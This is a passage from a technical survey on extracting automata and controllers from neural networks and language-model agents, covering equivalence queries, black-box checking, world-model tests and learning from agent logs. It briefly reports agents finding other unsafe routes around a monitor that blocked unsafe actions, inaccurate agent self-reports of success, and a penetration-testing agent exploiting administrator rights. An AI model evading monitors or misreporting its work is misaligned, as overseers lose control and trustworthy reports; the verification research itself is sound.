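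### Exact equivalence queries for binarized networks

Shih, Darwiche and Choi showed in 2019 that a teacher can answer equivalence queries exactly for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all $+1$ or $-1$. A neuron in such a network is active if and only if enough of its inputs have the right value, so a logical formula can represent the whole network. A SAT solver, which finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none, can then search for an input on which the network and the hypothesis differ. The teacher returns any such input as the counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the hypothesis matches the network on every input in the chosen region.

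Their hypotheses were binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test one feature at a time in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. Such a diagram closely resembles a DFA that reads the features in order, so an algorithm related to L* can learn it. Learning a diagram with $N$ nodes for $n$ features takes $N$ equivalence queries and $6N^2 + N\log n$ membership queries, according to *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023).

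Zhang and colleagues compared this method with their own, which builds the diagram directly from the network's weights. The test network had 64 inputs (8 by 8 black-or-white pixels), 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. It distinguished the digits 0 and 8 with 94% accuracy. Each diagram covers every image that differs from a starting image in at most a given number of pixels.

| Starting image | Pixels changed | Nodes in learned diagram | Time by learning | Time by direct construction |
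|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit 0 | up to 5 | 1 | 1.7 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| digit 0 | up to 7 | 2,202 | 37 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| digit 8 | up to 7 | 2,431 | 54 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| smiley face | up to 5 | 12,297 | 7 hours | 0.09 seconds |
| smiley face | up to 6 | none | over 8 hours (stopped) | 0.25 seconds |

The diagram with one node proves that the network gives the same answer for all 8.3 million images within five pixels of that 0, which no feasible random sample could do. But the solver needs the network's weights, and anyone who has them can build the diagram directly in a fraction of the time, so learning by queries had no practical advantage here.

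Direct construction also has limits. It worked for networks with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, but only in small regions around an image, and it timed out after eight hours on the full input space of a network with 64 inputs.

Solvers have improved since then. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues built one that also produces proofs for a separate program to check. On benchmarks, it certified 99% of the cases in which small changes to an input could not alter the network's output. The proof checking also exposed a bug in the solver. A faster solver shortens each equivalence query but does not shrink a diagram with thousands of nodes.

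*Query Learning Algorithm for Ordered Multi-Terminal Binary Decision Diagrams* (Nakamura, 2023) extends the learner to diagrams with more than two possible outputs and applies it to tree-based classifiers. Without a solver to answer equivalence queries, it checks the diagram only against training examples that the classifier labeled correctly, so the diagram may be wrong on any other input.

### Features nobody included

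A rule can mention only features that the investigator chose. Suppose the email filter also blocks every message that contains the word "invoice", and none of the test emails contain that word. The learner can then find rules that are correct for every combination of its features and still miss this behavior. An exact equivalence query would not help, because it covers the same combinations. Automata learned from agents have the same problem, because the investigator also chooses their alphabet.

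The wording of the test sentences matters for the same reason. Blum and colleagues cite evidence that changing the tense of such a sentence changes the link between gender and occupation in a model's answers. Their rules hold for one sentence pattern in the present tense. The test sentences also give periods of birth in phrases such as "before 1875", never as exact years, so a rule about that period might not hold for a sentence that gives the year as 1850.

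One reply is that the limitation is at least explicit. A rule about a stated set of sentences is a precise claim that others can check, and they can add any features they think are missing. Adding features takes few extra queries, since the query bounds for monotone DNF and Horn rules grow only in proportion to $n$. But the search for counterexamples can still take a lot of computation, because each new feature doubles the number of combinations.

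An investigator can also test whether the features are sufficient by wording the same combination of features in several ways. If a model answers "He" to one version and "She" to another, the pronoun depends on something the features leave out. This test would reveal an effect of tense quickly, but it would reveal the "invoice" rule only if someone happened to use that word.

The experiments on binarized networks avoid the problem by using every pixel as a feature, which leaves out nothing in the input but makes the result hard to read. A diagram with 12,297 nodes can give an exact count of the nearby images that the network classifies as an 8, but each of its tests concerns a single pixel, and no person could read it as a rule about the shape of a digit.

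## Checking a requirement against the extracted model

A computer can search all of an automaton with thousands of states, which is too large for a person to read. Given a requirement written as a second automaton, the search either finds a word that the extracted model accepts and the requirement forbids, or proves that no such word exists. The proof applies to the model, and only part of it carries over to the network.

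### Searching for violations

*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction. The requirement is a DFA that accepts the allowed words. Swapping its accepting and rejecting states gives a second DFA that accepts the violating words. The checker runs this second DFA and the extracted model side by side, looking for a reachable pair of states in which both accept. If there is none, the model satisfies the requirement. The search takes time proportional to the size of the combined automaton.

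Take the requirement "no payment before an approval" for the approval agent. Its automaton starts in a state called Start. An approval leads to Cleared, a payment leads to Violated, and neither of these states has an exit. The automaton of violations accepts only in Violated. Combined with the agent's three states, it gives five reachable pairs:

| Pair | After an approval | After a payment |
|---|---|---|
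| No approval, Start | Approved, Cleared | Breach, Violated |
| Approved, Cleared | same pair | No approval, Cleared |
| No approval, Cleared | Approved, Cleared | Breach, Cleared |
| Breach, Cleared | same pair | same pair |
| Breach, Violated | same pair | same pair |

A violation would appear in the table as a pair that combines Violated with either No approval or Approved, the two states in which the agent accepts. The table has no such pair, so the automaton satisfies the requirement.

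Now suppose the agent accepts an unapproved payment once an approval arrives, so that an approval leads from Breach to Approved. The last row then leads to the pair "Approved, Violated", and the search returns $pa$, the shortest log that this agent wrongly accepts.

This check finds only logs that the agent wrongly accepts, so an agent that rejects every log would pass. To find logs that the agent wrongly rejects, the checker needs a second automaton for the logs the agent must accept, and searches for one that the model rejects.

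### What each verdict says about the network

If the search finds a violating word $pa$ in the model, running the network on $pa$ once shows whether the violation is real. If the network accepts $pa$, it violates the requirement, however inaccurate the automaton is elsewhere. If the network rejects $pa$, the automaton is wrong about that word, and L* can use it as a counterexample. Suppose the requirement allows at most ten approvals per log. The three-state automaton accepts a log with eleven, because approvals loop at Approved. If the network rejects this log, it satisfies the requirement on that log and has a state that the learner missed.

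If the search finds nothing, the network may still violate the requirement on words where it differs from the model. Let $N$ be the set of words the network accepts, $H$ the set the model accepts, and $R$ the set the requirement allows. The search has shown that $H \subseteq R$. A word that the network accepts against the requirement lies outside $R$, hence also outside $H$, so the network and the model disagree on it. If the model disagrees with the network on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of words from $\mathcal{D}$, then

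$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}[N \setminus R] \;\leq\; \Pr_{\mathcal{D}}[N \setminus H] \;\leq\; \varepsilon.$$

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) proves that this bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for models learned with a PAC guarantee. The bound covers only words from $\mathcal{D}$, so both the tests and the search can miss a violation with a rare trigger, such as 20 payments in a row at the start of a log.

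Testing the network directly gives the same bound without an automaton. If 461 random words from $\mathcal{D}$ include no violation by the network, its violation rate is at most 1% with 99% confidence. For a single requirement, an automaton learned by random testing does not strengthen this guarantee. The automaton is still useful because searching it can find violations that random words miss, and because the same model can be checked against any number of requirements, including ones written later.

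*ProbGuard* (2025) applies the idea to agents built on language models. It uses recorded runs of the agent to learn a Markov chain, a model with probabilities on its transitions. The check then computes the probability that a run avoids unsafe states. The PAC guarantee depends on the agent behaving like a Markov chain over the chosen states.

### Checking during learning

Extracting the full automaton before checking it can waste most of the effort, since the learner may spend hours on details that have no bearing on the requirement. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, which checks every hypothesis as soon as the learner produces it. Pellen and colleagues measured the benefit on 77 models of conventional software, mainly network protocols. Where the full model was learnable, checking every hypothesis found the violations with only 3.4% of the queries needed when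 checking the final model alone. Their version also compares each answer with the requirement as it arrives. For the forgiving approval agent, this would report $pa$ before L* had built its first hypothesis, because $pa$ is among the first five queries.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Khmelnitsky and colleagues, applies black-box checking to neural networks. Each round begins with a hypothesis from L*:

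1. The checker searches the hypothesis for a violation.
2. If it finds one, it runs the network on that word. If the network accepts, the procedure stops with a certain violation. Otherwise L* gets the word as a counterexample.
3. If it finds none, the teacher draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Such a word goes back to L*. If there is none in the sample, the procedure reports that the network satisfies the requirement, with the bound above.

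The third step ignores words that the hypothesis wrongly accepts, because the bound does not depend on them.

To test the procedure, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols. They made 138 requirements by turning some rejecting states of these DFAs into accepting ones, so each requirement was somewhat more permissive than the language the network should have learned. They gave each run ten minutes and set both error parameters to 0.0005.

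| Procedure | Violations found | Average time | Average membership queries | Average length of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random testing only | 122 | 92 seconds | 286,063 | 111 |
| extract, then check | 30 | 444 seconds | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| check every hypothesis | 109 | 21 seconds | 28,318 | 11 |

Extracting an automaton first and then checking it worked poorly because the networks had learned their languages imperfectly. The final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 when the checker ran on every hypothesis.

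The comparison with random testing is less clear. Random testing found the most violations, and its long average time may be partly an artifact of its stopping rule, which requires about 16.6 million words without a violation, although about 15,200 would justify the same guarantee. Testing 16.6 million words would take about an hour and a half at the reported speed, so the 16 runs that found nothing must have hit the time limit. If the averages include those runs, they account for about three quarters of the total time.

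The table also shows that a pass can be weak evidence that a network meets the requirement. Checking every hypothesis missed at least 13 real violations. If the method's average of 21 seconds covers all the runs, at most four runs timed out, so at least nine ended with the verdict "satisfied" for a network that violates the requirement. This is compatible with the guarantee, which allows violations on up to 0.05% of words.

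The automaton clearly helps in generalizing from a violation. In one case the network wrongly accepted $abcee$, and the first four symbols formed a loop in the extracted automaton. The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final $e$, and the network wrongly accepted all of these words. They found similar families of violations for 81 of the 109 violations. Such a family points to a systematic fault in what the network learned, which is hard to see in a random word of 111 symbols.

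### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues learn the set of words that the network accepts but the requirement forbids, rather than the network's whole language. To answer a membership query, the teacher runs the network on the word, checks the word against the requirement, and answers yes only if the network accepts a forbidden word. Any yes therefore proves a violation. The requirement can be any program that decides whether a word is allowed, so it need not be regular. For a network trained on nested brackets, they used the nesting rule, which no DFA can express.

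For the correct approval agent, the learner queries $\varepsilon$, $a$ and $p$, gets "no" each time, and proposes the automaton that rejects everything. The equivalence query then runs random logs through the network and looks for violations. For any network, this procedure is plain random testing until it finds the first violation, unless a word of at most one symbol is already a violation. Once it has a violation, the learner builds an automaton of the faulty behavior, which testing cannot do.

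This explains the very short times in one of their experiments. They trained a network on a model of a cruise controller and required that no braking event occur before the driver has used the accelerator or switched on the controller, which has the same form as "no payment before an approval". With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the method found no violation, taking 0.004 seconds on average. Extracting an automaton took over a minute on average, and one of the five runs timed out. Three of the four extracted automata violated the requirement, but in a test on two million random sequences, the network rejected every sequence that these automata accepted in violation of the requirement. The violations probably came from the unfinished automata. Running the network on the shortest violating sequence from each automaton would have been a more direct test.

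Another network classified file system logs as normal or abnormal. On 33,600 test logs, it never classified an abnormal log as normal. Mayr and colleagues checked the requirement that it never classify a log as normal if the log contains one of 12 symbols that occur only in abnormal logs. Every run found violations, the first within a few seconds on average. Both results can be correct because the method tested the network on sequences that didn't come from real use, as the test logs had.

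Different runs can also give different results for the same network. A network trained on two kinds of brackets reached 99.6% accuracy. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.005$, one of five runs found a badly nested string that the network accepted. The other four apparently passed the network, judging by their running times of a few milliseconds.

### When random testing is enough

When violations are common, random testing finds one quickly, so a learner can't be much faster. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognize chains of contacts through which a disease could spread, using records of who met whom in hospitals, schools and other places. The requirement was that any two neighbors in a chain must have met. Random testing found a violation in all seven networks, taking 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 0.41 seconds for checking every hypothesis and 656 seconds for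 extracting a model first. Random testing and checking every hypothesis differed mainly in the length of the violations they found. For one network, random testing returned a chain of 71 people, while the other two methods returned two people who had never met.

Random testing is also enough when only a bound on the violation rate for a known distribution is needed. Learning is more useful when violations are rare but the hypothesis already contains the pattern behind them, as with the repeated loop.

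### When the right automaton is known

Sometimes the requirement fully determines the correct behavior. A street map determines which turns are legal at every intersection, and the rules of a board game determine every legal move. The automaton for Manhattan is too large to extract from the network and compare with the correct one, so Vafa and colleagues sample histories and test whether the model treats them as the correct automaton does. A continuation counts as allowed by the model if the probability of each symbol passes their 1% threshold.

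The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and samples 30 continuations that the model allows after the first. The model fails if it disallows any of them after the second. An approval agent that lets approvals stack would fail with the histories $aa$ and $a$, because it allows $pp$ after $aa$ but not after $a$.

The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. It uses the boundary between the states, which is the set of shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. For Approved and No approval, the boundary contains only $p$. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that really separates the two states.

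| Training data | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| taxi rides, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| taxi rides, shortest paths with varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| taxi rides, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Both Othello models played only legal moves when they chose every move. With 10% of the moves replaced by random legal ones, the model trained on championship games finished only 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other model. Good players avoid most positions, so their games contain little information about what is legal there.

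Vafa and colleagues also tested language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it usually accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score, which measures how often a model treats such pairs alike, was 0.21.

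The compression test is so strict that a model can score 0.50 while being right about almost every symbol. If the continuations average 40 symbols, the test checks 1,200 symbols per pair of histories, and independent errors on one symbol in 1,700 would make half the pairs fail. The random-walk model scored 100% on single-turn continuations.

### What later work found

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk taxi model. They could read the taxi's intersection from the activations, and when they edited the activations to encode a different intersection, the model chose the correct turn for that intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes. They also repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of histories. The activations encoded the correct, shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

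They trace the failures to what happens later in the ride. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping activation patterns. Long rides that are still far from their destination are very rare in the training data, and on these rides the pattern for the true position weakens and a wrong one can replace it. Moving the destination further away while leaving the two histories unchanged lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167.

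This undermines the claim that the model has no coherent map, but the model still behaves incorrectly. Whether two histories share a Myhill-Nerode state depends only on the model's behavior, not on its activations. A specification read off the internal map would include only legal turns, but in one test the model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides.

Training explains part of the original result. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and the standard model reached a compression score of 0.65. They then also trained the model to predict its next activation vector from the current vector and the next symbol, which pushes a transformer toward the update rule of a recurrent network. This raised compression to 0.71. With random detours at 75% of turns,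 it also raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. Training a model to predict several symbols ahead gave the same 95% but left compression at 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that it improves both measures on the shortest-path data.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) suggests that, in Othello, models tend to group positions that have the same legal next moves instead of learning the full state. This grouping amounts to a Myhill-Nerode test with continuations of length one. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where it helps somewhat because a model that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns still makes a legal turn.

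The 1% threshold weakens the tests because a symbol with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, replace the yes-or-no comparison with a measure of how much the model's probabilities differ. They require the difference to be small after histories that lead to the same state and large after histories that lead to different states.

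Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only for illegal moves. Chess has too many positions for an explicit automaton, but a program can check whether a move is legal. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models and let an opponent play against each from 1,000 openings. The strongest opponent looked one move ahead and chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a model trained on ten million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97% of games. An opponent that played random legal moves did so in 67%, and one that always chose the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, as in Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detours, did so in only 52%.

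All 24 models sometimes made illegal moves, although those with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. A model trained on 16 million human games seemed robust from familiar openings, but after 60 random opening moves, the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 86% of games.

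## Extracting models of agents that act in an environment

An agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions, whereas a bracket classifier reads the same string whatever it answers. If the agent opens a file, it sees the contents, and if it deletes the file, it later sees an error. Predicting a whole run therefore requires a model of both the policy and the environment. One wrong prediction can also lead the predicted run into situations that the real agent would never have reached.

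### Controllers and environments

A finite-state controller is an automaton that reads observations and chooses actions. It has a finite set $N$ of memory nodes, one of which is the start node. In node $n$, after observation $z$, it takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid n, z)$ and moves to node $n'$ with probability $\eta(n' \mid n, z)$.

The usual model of the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has states $s$ that the agent cannot see directly, an observation $O(s)$ for each state, and a probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Together, the controller and the POMDP form a Markov chain on pairs of an environment state and a memory node. With $z = O(s)$, its transition probabilities are

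$$P(s', n' \mid s, n) = \eta(n' \mid n, z) \sum_a \pi(a \mid n, z)\, T(s' \mid s, a).$$

The chain has no open choices left, so a program can compute the probability that it ever reaches a forbidden pair.

Suppose a controller pays an invoice as soon as it receives an approval. At each step without one, it pays anyway with probability 1% and otherwise waits. If an approval arrives after each wait with probability 20%, the probability $x$ of an unapproved payment satisfies $x = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.8\,x$, which gives 4.8%. With a slower approver who responds with probability 2%, the same controller makes an unapproved payment 34% of the time. Searching the controller alone would show that an unapproved payment is possible, but its probability also depends on the environment.

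### Small errors over long runs

Suppose an extracted controller disagrees with a deterministic agent on 0.1% of steps, measured on the histories that the agent visits in runs of 500 steps. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the disagreement rate at step $t$, then

$$\Pr[\text{any disagreement in 500 steps}] \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{500} \varepsilon_t = 500 \times 0.001 = 0.5.$$

The true figure may be much lower. It is 39% if the errors are independent, but only 0.1% if the controller is wrong at every step of one run in a thousand. Both cases have the same per-step error rate, so that rate alone does not determine the figure.

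The agent and the controller behave identically until their first disagreement, so the same bound limits the error in any probability computed from the controller. If the computed risk of an unapproved payment is 2%, the agent's risk could be as high as 52%. After the first disagreement, the controller may reach histories that the agent never reaches, and the measured rate does not apply to those.

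Guaranteeing this way that at most 1% of runs contain a disagreement requires a per-step disagreement rate of at most 1 in 50,000. Counting whole runs is more direct, since 299 independent runs without a disagreement are enough for 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs contain one. Dantas and colleagues describe a similar gap for monitors that block an agent's unsafe actions as it runs. The guarantees for these monitors cover only single steps or short stretches.

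### Recurrent policies for Atari games

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted Moore machines from recurrent networks that play Atari games. They recorded games played by each policy, including stretches in which it chose a random action 30% of the time, to cover more situations. They then trained two small networks to compress the recorded hidden states and screen features into codes made up of −1, 0 and 1. They inserted these networks into the policy and, where necessary, retrained it to match its original action probabilities. Finally, they recorded which code followed which. The resulting transition table is a Moore machine, which they minimized with a standard procedure.

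This method needs recorded runs and access to hidden states, but no membership or equivalence queries. The table shows the best-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest of them if there is a tie.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimizing | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
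| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

Some of these machines reveal things that are hard to notice by watching the games. The Pong machine uses no memory, because each observation leads to the same state whatever state the machine was in before. The Bowling machine has a single observation symbol, so it ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions that ends in a loop.

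In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The extracted machine doesn't press it, and the game times out. This error loses almost half the score, but it would barely change a disagreement rate averaged over all steps.

The machines are also harder to read than their size suggests. Each observation symbol is a code that a neural network computes from the screen, and Koul and colleagues had not yet worked out what all the codes mean. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) add in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimization can merge states with different meanings. This leaves the behavior unchanged but can hide why the policy acts as it does, so they start with the full machine and simplify it while preserving its main decision points.

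### Lexpop

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a system that produces controllers whose performance a program can compute exactly. Given a complete POMDP, Lexpop trains a recurrent network in a fast simulator of it and extracts a controller from the network. It then uses Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models, to evaluate the Markov chain formed by the controller and the POMDP. Training takes about 23 minutes and extraction takes 2 to 8 minutes.

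Both extraction methods start from the same recorded runs. These cover 4,001 steps in each of 256 parallel simulators, just over a million in total. The first method, Alergia, arranges the runs in a tree and merges nodes when a statistical test finds no difference between the actions recorded after them. If a finite controller underlies the network's behavior, Alergia finds it in the limit of unlimited data. With less data, the test can miss real differences, causing Alergia to merge nodes that should stay separate.

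The second method, called SIG, trains another network to imitate the recorded actions. This network can carry only one of a few memory nodes from each step to the next. The researchers extract the controller by running the imitation on every combination of node and observation. This queries the imitation exhaustively, but uses only recorded runs of the original network.

The table compares the results with SAYNT, a program that uses the POMDP to search for controllers directly. The first three rows give expected rewards, which are negative where the task is to keep penalties low, and the last three give the probability of reaching a target. Higher values are better in all rows. The values for the neural policy are estimates from simulation.

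| Benchmark | Environment states | Observations | SAYNT | Neural policy | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
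| drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

Extraction reduced performance only slightly here, and the extracted controllers clearly outperformed SAYNT's on the larger problems. The loss was larger when one policy had to work in a family of environments. For these families, Lexpop finds the environment in which the current controller does worst and adds it to the training set. This resembles the counterexample loop of L*, except that the counterexample is an environment, and it is used to improve the policy rather than a description of the policy.

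In one family of 7,056 environments, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. An imitation network without the memory limit performed as well as the original network, so the researchers attribute the gap to that limit.

Storm's guarantee covers the controller in the modeled environment. That is enough for Lexpop's purpose, because users can deploy the controller in place of the network. It is weaker evidence about the network itself, because Hudák and colleagues compare how well the two perform, and two policies can reach a target equally often by different routes. A controller with few memory nodes can still be a long specification. The controller for *evade* has three nodes, but with 158,000 observations it needs a table of about 474,000 entries.

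### Turning text into an alphabet

A POMDP comes with a list of observations. An agent built on a language model instead reads and writes free text, so somebody has to decide which messages count as the same symbol.

Cho and colleagues use fixed rules to assign a symbol to each message. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the name of the function. Otherwise, the symbol comes from an action tag or a command word, or, if the message has neither, from the sender's role and the type of content. This gives alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead converts each step into a vector, clusters the vectors, and uses statistical tests to detect labels that do not fit a Markov chain.

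In ATLAS, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have a language model choose the alphabet in three stages:

1. The model reads all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the system's responses.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and labels every step with an action and a response, such as "exploitable administrator rights".

The alphabet, like the choice of features for if-then rules, limits which rules a learner can find. Suppose a purchasing agent pays invoices below $1,000 immediately and larger ones only after an approval. If the alphabet has one symbol for every payment, the agent seems to skip approval at random. With separate symbols for small and large payments, its rule is easy to see if the investigator sets the boundary between them near $1,000.

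A finer alphabet leaves less data for each symbol. ATLAS used at most 400 steps per task, so with 40 symbols, each would appear at most ten times on average. Active learning has the further difficulty of translating symbols back into realistic text to ask queries, whereas learning from logs only requires translating text into symbols.

### Models from recorded runs

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ATLAS on an agent that tries to break into computers. The agent made 20 attempts on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with up to 20 turns per attempt, and Alergia learned a Markov chain for each machine. On one machine, the agent could discover that it was allowed to run any command as administrator. In the learned chain, it used this permission immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. This figure is rough because there were so few attempts. If it means 6 cases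 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is 12% to 54%.

Two of the chains had 57 and 41 states, and the researchers reduced each to seven. For the first, they kept only the shortest successful paths. For the second, they dropped unlikely transitions and merged loops. One merged loop included reading a file that mattered for success, so the reduced chain partly hides an important step.

Hints from the chains helped weaker models. A 14-billion-parameter model broke in on 1 of 60 attempts without help and on 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one action at a time. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the number rose from 3 to 17. The program also prevented repetition and detected dead ends, which may account for part of the gain. These tests show that the chains contain useful information about the task, but not how well the chains predict new runs of the original agent.

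Cho and colleagues test their automata on new runs and report replay fitness, the share of a run's symbols that the automaton can follow before it gets stuck. It is at least 0.997 on all twelve datasets, but an automaton that accepts too many sequences can also score this high. Each of their automata has one state per action, so it records only which actions can follow which. The automata reject at least 99.9% of shuffled runs, but on some datasets they accept more than a third of runs with one step missing.

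The automaton can violate a requirement that the agent satisfies. Suppose an agent always logs in before it reads data, and a typical run is *login, search, read*. Other runs consist of a single *search*. Both kinds of run reach the same state after *search*, so the automaton also accepts *search, read*, which violates the requirement that a login must come first.

The automata are more successful at predicting failure. Fitness alone does not distinguish failed runs from successful ones, but a classifier that also uses how often a run visits each state and how unusual its transitions are can reach an AUROC of up to 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A simple early-warning rule for SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, did slightly worse than flagging every run would have. The rule scored 0.904 on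 F1, a measure that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, while flagging every run would have scored 0.914 because 84% of the runs failed.

Cho and colleagues also found that one automaton fits the runs of four different language models perfectly. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape the pattern of actions more than the model does. The perfect fit only weakly supports this, since they built the automaton from the runs of all four. The automata they built for each model separately are better evidence, because they share most of their heavily used transitions. Even so, an automaton that records only the last action would not show many of the differences between models.

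*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* describes a method that uses 2 to 10 successful runs of a task to learn which steps are essential. It merges the runs into one graph, using image comparison and, in doubtful cases, a language model to decide whether two screenshots show the same state. A state is essential if every path to the end passes through it. If a loading screen appears in only some runs, the method treats it as optional. A new run passes if it contains the essential states in the right order.

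After three training runs, the method correctly classified all 25 test runs, while the agent's own reports of success were 82.2% accurate. It was worse at finding the cause of a failure, identifying 8 of 11 product bugs and 1 of 3 mistakes by the agent. All the runs involved one artificial bug, a missing extension in a code editor, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the method would perform on other tasks.

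The method also has two weaknesses as a specification. It would treat an optional step as essential if the step appeared in all three training runs, and a step that appears in 80% of correct runs has a 51% chance of doing so. And it always allows extra steps, so an agent could delete the user's files between two essential states and still pass.

### Queries or recorded runs

None of these methods for language-model agents lets the learner choose its own queries to the agent. One reason is the time this would take. For an agent with 25 states and 20 symbols, the computer-checked bound for L# is 13,807 queries if no counterexample is longer than 40 symbols. At five minutes per run, that many queries would take 48 days, not counting the tests needed to find counterexamples or the repetitions needed because a language model may respond differently each time.

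Resetting before each query can also take a lot of time or effort. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) reports that methods that avoid resets often require every state to be reachable from every other, but an agent that has sent an email or made a payment cannot return to its earlier state. *Active vs. Passive* (2022) reports that interaction was the bottleneck even when researchers learned models of ordinary Bluetooth devices.

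But recorded runs don't show how the agent would respond to requests nobody made. If no user ever requested payment of an unapproved invoice, the log is consistent with both an agent that would refuse and one that would pay, and more runs of the same kind don't help. A passive learner can identify the right automaton if the log happens to contain what *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) calls a characteristic sample. An active learner collects such a sample by querying the agent for the missing examples.

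Experience with Bluetooth devices supports this. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) reports that passive learning from random inputs needs far more data than active learning to cover the same behavior, and that active learning is more likely to capture rare events.

Knowing an agent's entire policy in one environment can still leave its aim uncertain. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use an agent's optimal behavior to try to recover the automaton that determines its rewards. Some of the automaton's transitions may never occur in the given environment, so the method can identify the automaton only up to differences that do not affect behavior there.

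Logs can also become outdated when the environment changes. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions. But in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes. A model learned from runs without the monitor would include those routes only if the agent had already used them.

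Some methods combine active and passive learning. *Database-assisted automata learning* (Walinga, Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) answers the learner's queries from a database of logs. This is fast and harmless, but the database can only return what the system has already done. *Uses of Active and Passive Learning in Stateful Fuzzing* (2024) suggests giving a passive learner runs generated by a fuzzer, a program that sends unusual and malformed inputs. This can be much faster than active learning, but the result depends on how good the fuzzer is.

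Simulators and resettable environments largely solve the problem of slow queries. Running 100 copies of a test environment in parallel cuts the 48 days to about half a day. An investigator can also write the first part of a transcript, including invented tool results, and ask the model only for its next action, which takes one call instead of a whole run. The answers are informative about real use only if the invented results are realistic. For agents without a test environment, recorded runs may be the only data available.

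Where a test environment exists, logs can also show which queries to ask first. Cho and colleagues' automaton for SWE-agent has 25 states and 24 symbols, and it contains transitions for 51 of the 600 state-symbol pairs. Some of the other 549 transitions may be impossible, the agent may avoid some, and it may never have had occasion to take others. Testing each of them once, one at a time, would take under two days at five minutes per test.

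## Noisy, random and context-dependent answers

L* needs one fixed answer for each word, but a language model that samples its answers may accept a word on one run and reject it on the next. The model's answers can also depend on the text around the question.

### One wrong cell

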